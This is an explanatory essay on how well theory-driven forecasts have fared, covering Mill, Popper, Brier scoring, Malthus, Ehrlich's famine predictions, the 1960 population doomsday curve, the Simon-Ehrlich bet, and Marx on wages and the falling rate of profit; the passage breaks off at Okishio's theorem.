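# The track record of theory-driven forecasts in economics and social science

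## What a theory-driven forecast is and how to score one

Economists and other social scientists have often predicted large events from a general theory of how people behave. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich used the old theory that population outgrows food to forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur. From the 1960s, financial economists argued that share prices already reflect what investors know, so most professional fund managers would fail to beat the market after fees, and most have failed.

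Both are theory-driven forecasts, which are forecasts derived mainly from a general account of how a system works. Forecasters can also use past data. They can extrapolate, for example by predicting that wheat yields will grow by 2% next year because they have grown by 2% a year so far, or they can use a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in comparable cases. Many arguments about advanced AI use general principles to make predictions about systems that nobody has built yet. People disagree about whether to compare these arguments with physics, where theory has predicted very well, or with economics, where its record is mixed.

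*Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (Mill, 1844) describes two camps that reason differently about politics. Asked whether absolute kings will use their power for their subjects or against them, the self-described "practical men" would look at how past despots had behaved. "Theorists" would ask how people in general behave when nobody can check them, and would conclude that a despot will rule badly. They would hold to that conclusion even if no absolute king had ever lived. Mill pointed out that both camps rely on experience, but the practical men want experience of kings specifically, while the theorists accept experience of people in general.

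Mill sided with the theorists because nobody can experiment on nations. A clean test of trade restrictions would need two countries that differ only in their trade policy, and we will never find such a pair. But we can observe human motives separately and work out what they would produce together. Mill reserved past cases for checking the result, since comparing forecast and outcome is often the only way a theorist can discover that he left out a cause. He thought the best reasoners were most at risk of missing such an omission, because they easily mistake a tight, coherent deduction for a true one and so are less likely to suspect that anything is missing.

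### Conditions and tendencies

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as "if the city caps rents, builders will put up fewer flats." An unconditional forecast has no such condition. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that most predictions in natural science are conditional, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains. To predict an eclipse unconditionally, an astronomer needs to know the laws of motion and also that the conditions they require hold and will continue to hold. Astronomers know this because empty space isolates the solar system and its motions repeat. Society is not isolated and keeps changing, so Popper thought that our ability to predict eclipses gives us no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

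Popper also argued that nobody can foresee the course of history, because new discoveries change it and nobody can know today what people will only discover later. This is a strong argument against forecasts of where a whole society is heading, but a weaker one against narrow forecasts about situations that recur. Fund managers, for example, compete every year under much the same rules, which is fairly close to the repetition Popper asked for, and forecasting their average results does not require guessing what anyone will invent.

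Conditional forecasts are safer to make and harder to score. If the condition is never met, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. A warning may also change the policy that would have made it come true. A forecaster who predicted a disaster unconditionally can claim afterwards that he only meant it would happen if nothing changed, so it matters whether the original text stated that condition.

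Some theories support only a claim about a tendency, which is weaker than a conditional forecast. A tendency is a real causal pressure that other causes may outweigh, so it may not show in the outcome. Mill's example was a balloon, which rises even though gravity pulls it down. He thought that when theorists go wrong, they have usually predicted a result after showing only a tendency towards it. Drysdale, in *The Life and Writings of Thomas R. Malthus* (1892), described the law of population as a tendency of population to increase faster than agriculture can supply food. Such a tendency is compatible with famine, but also with two centuries of plentiful food.

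That compatibility is a problem as well as a defence. Economists often qualify their laws with *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". The philosophers Earman and Roberts, in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, object that nobody has given an acceptable account of how laws qualified in this way avoid being trivial. If a law holds except when something interferes, and the theorist has no list of what may interfere, almost any failure can be put down to interference. Mill's partial answer was that interfering causes have laws of their own, as friction does in mechanics, and a theorist who knows those laws can include their effects in the calculation. This works when somebody has measured the interfering causes. Social forecasters often know the direction of each effect but not its size, so they cannot work out the net effect from the theory alone.

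### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

Even with a sound theory, a forecast requires auxiliary assumptions, which are premises from outside the core theory. For example, an economist who knows that people buy less petrol when the price goes up still has to assume something about incomes, the weather and the number of electric cars to forecast next year's sales.

A forecaster whose prediction fails can always blame a premise other than the theory, because the failure proves that at least one premise is false but does not show which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem recognized this more than a century ago, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Rubin (2025), in *Popper, Lakatos, & the Replication Crisis*, finds that the philosopher Imre Lakatos conceded the same point, holding that theories about causes are never open to strict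 logical refutation.

Astronomers twice tried to save Newton's theory from a failed prediction by rejecting an auxiliary assumption. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory predicted, so astronomers dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Mercury's orbit remained a puzzle until Einstein replaced the theory with general relativity.

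In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, Lakatos (1973) argued that a healthy line of research keeps predicting new facts. The prediction of Neptune met that standard because astronomers could check it by pointing a telescope at the calculated spot. Worrall, another philosopher of science, grants that Neptune was an ad hoc addition, made specifically to remove the conflict between Newton's theory and the data, but he considers it legitimate because it increased the theory's content. Lakatos's example of bad practice was Marxism. Its defenders explained rising living standards and a revolution in backward Russia, but in his view they made up all their explanations after the event.

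The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) added in *Appraising and Amending Theories* that a theory deserves this much trouble only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of correct predictions that would be a very strange coincidence if the theory were false. Newton's theory had many such successes. For example, Edmond Halley used it to forecast the return of a comet decades ahead, and the comet came back after his death.

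Vulcan passes both tests, though, because the theory behind it had an excellent record and observers could look for the planet. So the tests identify the rescues worth trying, but finding out whether a rescue is right takes a separate check of the new premise. For a social forecast, that means asking whether the blamed assumption concerns something people can examine independently of the failure, such as a harvest, a tax rate or the outbreak of a war. The excuse is stronger if the forecaster wrote the assumption down beforehand. Few social theories have a record like Newton's, which is a reason to be stricter with them.

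### Scoring probabilities

When a forecaster attaches probabilities to many events, measuring calibration and discrimination is a better way to judge the forecasts than arguing over premises. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

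A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Collins calls such a person a fence-sitter in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

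The Brier score combines the two qualities in one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau. In the form common today it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

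Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain every time and wrong every time. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his original scale runs from 0 to 2.)

Take a set of events that happen 60% of the time, and three forecasters who each give the same probability for all of them.

| Stated probability | Score when the event happens (60% of cases) | Score when it does not (40% of cases) | Average |
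|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 90% is right that the events happen more often than not. She still scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, because the four events in ten that don't happen add so much to her score. If events happen with frequency *q* and a forecaster always says *p*, the average score in the table is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is 0.24 here, and nobody who gives the same number for every event can score below it. The second term grows as *p* moves away from *q*, and is 0.09 for the forecaster at 90% and 0.01 for the one at 50%.

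A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and Kolassa describes the Brier score as a very common one. Brier wanted this property because he worried that weather forecasters would game the scoring system instead of studying the weather. He wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

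Judging a forecaster by this score requires many forecasts. If an economist gives a depression a 90% chance and none comes, that forecast scores 0.81, but the 90% may still have been right, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. Most famous theory-driven forecasts are of single events like this, and many included no probability.

### Benchmarks and reference classes

A score means little until it is compared with what a simple forecast would have scored on the same events. Brier's paper includes ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecaster scored about 0.10 on the scale used above. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster had skill. In a desert where it rains one day in twenty, saying 5% every day would score just under 0.05, and a forecaster who scored 0.10 would be doing worse than that.

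The constant 30% is an example of a naive benchmark, the forecast of a simple rule such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". A benchmark does not have to rest on good reasoning. Popper was right that trends are a poor basis for prediction, because a trend is only a fact about the past and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. But a naive forecast takes little effort to make, and a theory that cannot beat it has added nothing to the forecast, however much it may explain. The comparison can also favor the theory. "No change" misses a sudden break, so a theory that gave the break even a modest chance did better than the rule.

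A base rate is another benchmark, but someone has to choose which past cases to count. These cases are called the reference class. Suppose the question is whether a certain military government will fall within five years. One analyst counts all governments, another only military ones, and a third only military governments in poor countries that recently lost a war. Each gets a different frequency. Narrowing the class removes cases that barely resemble the new one, but it may leave only four. No formula settles the choice, because it depends on which features matter, and a view about that is already a small theory. Mill made much the same point about the practical men, who he thought could not take one step without theorizing.

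### What to ask about a past forecast

Since most of the well-known forecasts are single events without probabilities, the way to compare them is to put the same questions to each.

1. What did the theory imply? It may have supported only a tendency, or a conditional forecast that its author or his followers later repeated without the condition.
2. Did the forecast have a date or a number? Without one, its defenders can always say that the event is still on its way.
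3. What would a naive benchmark have said at the time, using only the data then available?
4. What happened?
5. Which premise held or broke? If the forecast failed, the fault may lie in the core theory or in an auxiliary assumption, and it needs evidence other than the failure to tell them apart. A forecast that came true needs the same examination, because two false premises can cancel out.

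## Malthus, Ehrlich and the famines that did not come

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to answer William Godwin and other writers who expected human society to keep improving without limit. He began with two premises he thought nobody would dispute, that people need food and that they will go on having children. He believed population had doubled every 25 years where land was plentiful, as in the United States. He argued that farmers could not keep doubling their harvests, because they would have to turn to poorer and poorer land. At best, they might add an amount equal to the present harvest every 25 years.

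Malthus calculated growth for the whole earth, starting from a billion people. In his calculation, population doubles every 25 years, while food supply grows by its original amount over the same period. After 200 years, population reaches 256 times its starting size and food supply reaches 9 times. After 225 years, the figures are 512 and 10.

Malthus used these numbers to argue that something must be holding population down all the time. They are not a forecast, since nobody can live on a twenty-eighth of a ration. He called the possible causes "checks". Positive checks, such as famine, disease and war, raise the death rate, and preventive checks, mainly late marriage, lower the birth rate. In 1798 he thought that every check amounted to misery or vice, and therefore that a society without poverty could not last.

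In 1803 Malthus published a second edition, about four times as long as the first. He added a check on population that was neither misery nor vice, "moral restraint", by which he meant delaying marriage until one could support a family and staying chaste until then. This made his gloomy forecast conditional, since the poor would stay poor unless they married later. He wrote in the new preface that he had tried to soften the harshest conclusions of the first edition. He also wrote that he could have entrenched himself "in an impregnable fortress" if he had kept to general views, but that such views rarely do any practical good. Mill and others later worried about this same weakness in tendency claims.

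### How well the model fits the centuries before 1800

In Malthus's theory, a better plough makes people richer only for a while, because couples then marry earlier, fewer children die, and the population grows until each person has as little as before. A plague should make the survivors richer until the population recovers, as happened in England. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348–49, and labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. They fell again when the population recovered in the sixteenth century.

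Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries and found that places with more fertile land and an earlier start in farming had much denser populations by 1500, but no clear advantage in income per person. This fits Malthus's theory, although income figures for 1500 are rough reconstructions. The evidence for the year-to-year mechanism looks weaker. Nicolini (2007), in *Was Malthus Right?*, used English records of wages, births and deaths and found that low wages stopped raising deaths during the seventeenth century, and that wages stopped affecting births before 1740. Malthus therefore described earlier history fairly well, but his description was already going out of date in England when he published it.

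World population was close to one billion in 1800 and is now a little over eight times that. Malthus's food series, which he offered as a generous upper limit, rises from one to ten in about the same time. Farmers have beaten that series since 1950, because population has more than tripled in 75 years and food per person has also risen. But no improvement in farming could have kept up with the 512-fold increase in his population series. His most important premise was that people who become better off will have more surviving children. Instead, they chose to have fewer, from the nineteenth century in Europe and later almost everywhere. Many did so by using contraception within marriage, which Malthus had counted as a vice.

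### The forecasts for the 1970s

In their 1967 book *Famine 1975!*, William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, argued that nothing begun that year could avert a famine in 1975. The people who would become parents in the next decade were already alive, and a new crop takes years to breed, test and spread. The United States held most of the world's spare grain and, they thought, would have to choose whom to feed. They proposed sorting countries as army surgeons sort the wounded, and they put India, Egypt and Haiti among those beyond saving.

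Ehrlich (1968) praised their proposal in *The Population Bomb* and made a similar forecast. He wrote in the prologue that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." He added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. By making the forecast about as unconditional as possible, Ehrlich ruled out in advance the excuse that people had heeded the warning and acted.

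Ehrlich combined Malthus's argument with two trends. World population was doubling every 37 years, and the population of poor countries every 20 to 35. There, he wrote, food production fell a little further behind population each year, and the "logical conclusion" was mass starvation. He knew that birth rates had fallen in rich countries as they industrialized, but he expected poor countries to run out of food before they industrialized. He thought the next nine years would probably settle the matter.

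Other passages in the first edition were more cautious. Ehrlich set out an optimistic view, in which the existing level of misery would last perhaps two more decades, and a pessimistic one, in which massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's." He said that most of the evidence favored the pessimists and that people should plan accordingly. A reader who takes the book as a whole might therefore read the forecast as extending to about 1983 and as less than certain, although the prologue supports neither the later date nor the uncertainty.

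The book also contained three scenarios, short stories about future wars, plagues and famines, which Ehrlich told readers to treat as possibilities and not predictions. Gizmodo's *The Population Bomb* recounts that even the most hopeful one had perhaps half a billion people starving. Critics have often confused these stories with his forecasts. CathNews' *The unrealised horrors of the population explosion* (2015) lists among his predictions that 65 million Americans would starve, but that figure comes from a 1970 magazine piece that Ehrlich wrote as if looking back from the year 2000. Neither the prologue nor his remark that he would take even money on England not existing in 2000 was a scenario, however, and the remark is one of the few places where he gave odds.

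### What happened

The death rate is the clearest test of Ehrlich's forecast, because he named it in the forecast and governments record it. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*, it fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90. The article also reports that calories per person have risen by 24%, even though population has more than doubled. Counts of famine deaths in the 1970s total a few million, most of them in Cambodia and Bangladesh.

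Deaths from hunger outside famines are harder to count, since an underfed child usually dies of an infection. In 2009 Ehrlich estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Even if that is right, those deaths were spread over some forty years, at five to seven million a year. He had put the figure for 1968 at three and a half million or more and called it "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. To reach even 200 million within the 1970s, 20 million people would have had to starve every year.

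In 1968 the world's death rate had been falling for decades, and Ehrlich would have been right if he had simply predicted that it would keep falling. He was writing just after India's monsoons failed in 1965 and 1966, which made recent food production look worse than the longer trend.

The famines that did occur also fit the theory poorly. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while prices rose sharply, so they could not buy the food that was available. The worst famine of the century, in China from 1959 to 1961, killed tens of millions, largely because the government took grain from villages based on invented harvest figures.

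### Which premise broke

People usually attribute the forecast's failure to higher crop yields, trade and falling birth rates. These factors mattered to different degrees and at different times.

Falling birth rates can explain very little of why the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not come. There were about 3.55 billion people in 1968. If the population had kept doubling every 37 years, as he assumed, it would have reached 3.55 × 2^(12/37) = 4.4 billion in 1980, and the actual figure was 4.4 billion. His assumption about population growth was almost exactly right for the period in which he expected the famines, so his error must have been about food.

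Higher yields were the main reason the famines did not come. Plant breeders led by Norman Borlaug in Mexico had developed short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could give it far more fertilizer. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. New rice varieties brought similar gains elsewhere in Asia, and an average hectare of cereals now yields about three times as much as it did in the early 1960s.

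Some of this was visible when the forecasters were writing. William Gaud, the head of the US foreign aid agency, named the "green revolution" in a speech in March 1968, two months before the first printing of Ehrlich's book. Anybody could have checked the auxiliary assumption that poor countries could not raise yields quickly against that spring's harvest. The Paddocks were right that new crops take many years to breed, but they gave too little weight to the fact that Borlaug had started in the 1940s.

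Trade and food aid made up for food shortfalls. The United States shipped about a fifth of its wheat crop to India during the drought of 1966. Egypt, which the Paddocks had judged beyond saving, has more than tripled its population and is one of the world's largest importers of wheat. Ehrlich had dismissed trade as a solution. He called most rich countries overpopulated because they could not feed themselves from their own land, and he warned that they would find their money "rather indigestible" once nobody had food left to sell. In making that argument, he assumed the worldwide shortage that it was meant to help establish.

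Falling birth rates mattered later, because without them the crisis would only have been delayed by a few decades. Women had about five children each in the late 1960s and have a little over two today. At Ehrlich's doubling rate, there would now be about 10.5 billion people instead of 8.3 billion. Cohen's *Beyond Population* describes the century from 1950 to 2050 as having both the fastest population growth ever and the largest voluntary slowdown. Birth rates also fell in countries such as Bangladesh while they were still poor, which Ehrlich's account of industrialization gave no reason to expect. The worry has since reversed in much of Europe and East Asia. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) points out that governments there are trying to raise very low birth rates. Some economists had also feared a shrinking population in the 1930s.

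### The curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois forecast in the journal *Science* that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They did not expect famine, because they argued that technology had kept people fed throughout that period and would continue to do so. Instead, they wrote, our descendants would be "squeezed to death."

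Their theory took up about a page. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food. Human beings can talk to each other and cooperate, so the three authors supposed that a larger population would be better at mastering nature and would therefore grow faster. If *N* is the number of people, they assumed that the growth rate per person is *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *a*₀ and *k* are constants. Total growth is that rate times *N*:

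d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

The solution of this equation is

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and *N* becomes infinite. They fitted the curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and got *K* = 179 billion, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, which falls on 13 November. (It was also von Foerster's birthday.)

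Since *k* is almost 1, the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so the population doubles every time the remaining years halve. Compound growth at a steady rate, by contrast, takes the same time for each doubling and never reaches infinity.

| Year | Years left | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
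| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For more than thirty years the curve was, if anything, too low. Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that world population was still ahead of the forecast, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Population then quickly fell below the curve. Steady growth of 2% a year from the three billion people of 1960 would have given 9.8 billion in 2020, which is also too high but far closer than the curve's 26.6 billion.

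An infinite population is impossible, so the curve was certain to fail at some point. Its failure still counts against the assumption that more people always means faster growth. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the article appeared, and has more than halved since. The theory did not account for couples choosing how many children to have. But DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, acknowledges that the three authors were right about food, where the Malthusians were wrong.

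The case is better evidence about fitting curves than about reasoning from theory. Two thousand years of data lay within about 7% of the line, and the authors gave their date a margin of only five and a half years either way. That margin covered errors in the fit if the formula was correct, but not the chance that the formula would stop applying. The data also did not determine the date. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with its doomsday around 2100 and *k* = 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

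### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon disagreed with Malthus's followers and thought that population growth would make resources less scarce. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or invent a substitute. A larger population has more people who can invent one. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and Ehrlich and the physicists John Holdren and John Harte accepted.

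Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, because the metals' combined real price had fallen by more than half.

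The timing of the bet favored Simon. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and the cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them. Those periods overlap, so they provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests, and over ten years booms and slumps can hide a slow trend. Simon's win is therefore weak evidence for his theory. A win for Ehrlich would probably not have supported his forecast of famine either, since expensive metals do not cause food shortages.

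In 1995, Simon offered to bet again, on any measure of human welfare. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied by proposing to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air, less tropical forest and less cropland per person. Simon refused because most of the trends described the environment rather than human welfare. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) checked the trends they could measure and found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the first decade. Each side could predict the quantities its own theory covered. They disagreed over whether a warmer planet with less forest would leave people worse off, and neither bet tested that.

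### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the argument about population and food with a computer model that also included industry, pollution and natural resources. These factors affected one another in the model. For example, industry used up resources and pollution cut harvests. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how people behaved, growth continued into the twenty-first century, and then industry and population collapsed. This forecast was conditional on that assumption, and the book also included runs in which early action prevented the collapse.

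Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, found that the data up to 2000 followed the standard run well. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, found a closer match with two other runs. One assumed twice the resources and ended in collapse, and the other assumed very rapid technical progress and ended in a much milder decline. The runs stay close together while everything is growing and separate only around the turning point, so agreement up to 2020 is little evidence for or against a later collapse. Von Foerster's curve also fit the data well until the 1990s.

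### Ehrlich's defense and the quarrel after his death

Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who co-wrote the book but was not credited on the cover, reassessed it in a 2009 article. They admitted that they had underestimated how fast the new crops would spread. They called the scenarios their biggest tactical mistake, because critics kept quoting them as predictions. But they maintained that the book had been too optimistic, since it said little about climate change, and that it had helped to lower birth rates. It may have done so, but that cannot explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s did not happen, because population grew as fast in that decade as Ehrlich had assumed.

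Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and the obituaries divided over how much his failed forecast should count. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* conceded that the predicted deaths "may have been premature or wrong." "Premature" might suit Malthus, who gave no date, but not Ehrlich, whose forecast was about the 1970s. Population Connection (2026), the advocacy group he co-founded, printed his own last version of the defense, that the world had financed its population problem "with a credit card issued by the atmosphere." This claim is serious and can be checked, since modern farming depends on fossil fuels and is draining the groundwater in places such as the Punjab. But it is a new forecast with no date, and even if it came true, the one about the 1970s would still be false.

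In November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that it gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She also objected that it left out Ehrlich's wish for the United States to press India into sterilizing men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized more than eight million people, in some cases requiring the operation for a ration card. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, wrote that Ehrlich's stress on population had influenced oppressive policies. India had its own family planning program from the early 1950s, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Ehrlich's book.

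In his final chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich argued that acting on a false alarm would do no harm, since people would still end up better fed and better housed. His answer left out the harm that coercive population control could do to the people subjected to it.

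## Marx on wages, profits and revolution

Karl Marx also expected wages to stay low under capitalism. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, points out that Malthus, David Ricardo and Marx all thought real wages, meaning what a wage will buy, would stay roughly constant as industry grew. Malthus attributed this to population growth. Marx rejected that explanation and believed that employers would replace workers with machines, and that the unemployed, whom he called the "industrial reserve army", would compete with everyone who still had a job.

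Marx and Friedrich Engels expected workers to get poorer, the rate of profit to fall, and workers to overthrow capitalism. These forecasts rest on different premises, though people often treat them as a single failed prophecy that capitalism would collapse. The forecasts about wages and profits are also hard to reconcile.

### Wages

Marx's readers distinguish between absolute immiseration, in which workers can buy less than before, and relative immiseration, in which they get a smaller share of what they produce even if they can buy more. Marx wrote passages that support each reading.

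In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels forecast absolute immiseration, writing that the modern labourer "becomes a pauper" and that pauperism grows faster than population and wealth. But in *Wage Labour and Capital*, based on lectures he had given a few months earlier, Marx compared the worker to the owner of a small house. If someone builds a palace next door, the house looks like a hut, and even if the owner enlarges it, he will feel worse off as long as the palace grows as fast. Marx therefore distinguished real wages from relative wages, which are labour's share of the new value compared with capital's.

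By the time he published *Capital* (1867), Marx was writing that the labourer's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse." He meant toil, insecurity and ignorance as well as pay. He added that many circumstances modify this law and that he would not analyse them there. Wage statistics cannot test this claim, because it is supposed to hold whether pay is high or low, but they can test the other two claims.

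Allen's figures for Britain show two very different periods:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered to its old level by around 1900. Allen calls the early period "Engels' pause", after Engels's 1845 book on the English working class. Some workers did worse than the average. Schwartz's hostile account of Marx, *The Communist Manifesto and the Lure of Scientific Socialism* (2018), reports that the real wages of Manchester cotton workers fell by 15% in the ten years after 1832.

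Britain had plenty of relative immiseration, and some absolute immiseration, when Marx and Engels were young. Like Malthus, they described a pattern at about the time it was ending. A prediction in 1848 that wages would go on stagnating would also have been wrong, but by less than a prediction of mass pauperism.

Allen explains the change with a model in which investment comes out of profits. New technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose and capitalists had more to invest. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital to make full use of the technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. If that is right, the growth of capital eventually raised wages, whereas Marx expected it to keep them down. Other historians give more weight to the Napoleonic Wars, the tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846, and the cheap American grain that arrived after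 1870.

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes that there was a pause. He believes that real wages grew faster than Allen's figures show and total output more slowly, so that manual workers gained more from the industrial revolution than anyone else. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing. The dispute affects how accurately Marx described the years before 1840, but it doesn't rescue his forecast, because both sides agree that wages rose a great deal afterwards.

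Marx addressed some of this in *Capital*. William Gladstone, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament in 1863 that the rich were growing richer and the poor less poor. Marx replied that, if so, the working class had remained "relatively just as poor." He also disputed that food had become cheaper, citing the accounts of the London Orphan Asylum, and said that lack of space forced him to concentrate on the worst-paid industrial workers and on farm labourers. His own figures do not support what he had written in 1848. The number of paupers in England rose by about 14% between 1855 and 1865, slightly faster than the population, but taxable profits rose by about 50% over much the same period.

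Marx's prediction of relative immiseration, that workers' share of income would fall, has held up better recently. Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021) estimate in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* that the share of world income going to profits grew by about 0.3% a year from 1981 to 2019, or roughly an eighth in total. If profits had started at 40% of income, they would have ended at 45%, and labour's share would have fallen from 60% to 55%. Some groups have also become poorer in absolute terms. The sociologist Vidal notes in *Was Marx wrong about the working class?*, a defence of Marx, that real wages fell between 1969 and 2008 for American men aged 25 to 44 who had only finished high school.

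But labour's share in Britain fell, recovered completely by around 1900 and then fell again in the decade before the First World War, so its decline does not look like a law. Workers in every industrial country can now buy several times what their predecessors could in 1848.

### The falling rate of profit

Marx derived his forecast about profits in *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels assembled from his manuscripts and published in 1894. He divided what a capitalist spends into constant capital, *c*, which pays for machines, buildings and materials, and variable capital, *v*, which pays wages. In his theory, machines only pass on their own cost to the product, while workers create new value. The part of that new value that workers do not get back as wages is surplus value, *s*, and all profit comes from it. The rate of profit is therefore

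*r* = *s* / (*c* + *v*)

Competition forces capitalists to use more and more machinery per worker, so *c* grows faster than *v*. To use Marx's own numbers, suppose that *c*, *v* and *s* are all 100. The rate of profit is then 100/200, or 50%. If *c* rises to 300 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 100/400, or 25%, even though employers take as much from each worker as before.

If *s* doubles to 200, however, the rate of profit returns to 200/400, or 50%. Marx knew this, and he listed longer hours and more intense work as the leading counteracting influence. He also listed wages below their normal level, foreign trade, cheaper machines and materials, and unemployed people whom new industries can hire at low wages. Cheaper machines may be the most important of these. The technical progress that leads factories to use more equipment also makes each piece cheaper. If the cost of the equipment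 falls from 300 to 100 while *s* stays at 100, the rate of profit is again 50%. Technical progress also makes food and clothing cheaper, so employers can spend less on wages without reducing what workers can buy.

For these reasons, *Capital Vol. III* says the law "acts only as a tendency", with effects that become striking only in certain circumstances and after long periods. Marx wrote this in the 1860s, so his followers did not invent the qualification later as an excuse. But he did not measure the opposing forces, so nobody could use the law to forecast profits for a given century.

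According to one argument, the rate of profit must eventually fall despite any counteracting forces. If working hours are fixed and the workers in the example create 200 of new value, *s* could not exceed 200 even if they worked for nothing, so the rate of profit could not exceed 200/*c*. That ceiling is 67% when *c* is 300 and 10% when *c* is 2,000. If *c* grows without limit while the number of workers stays the same, the rate must eventually fall. The argument fails if machines become cheaper as fast as firms install them, because *c* is the value of the machines, not their number.

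### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio raised a more serious problem. A capitalist will adopt a new technique only if it lowers costs at current prices and wages. Okishio proved that if capitalists follow this rule and real wages stay constant, the general rate of profit will rise once prices have adjusted, however much machinery the new technique requires.

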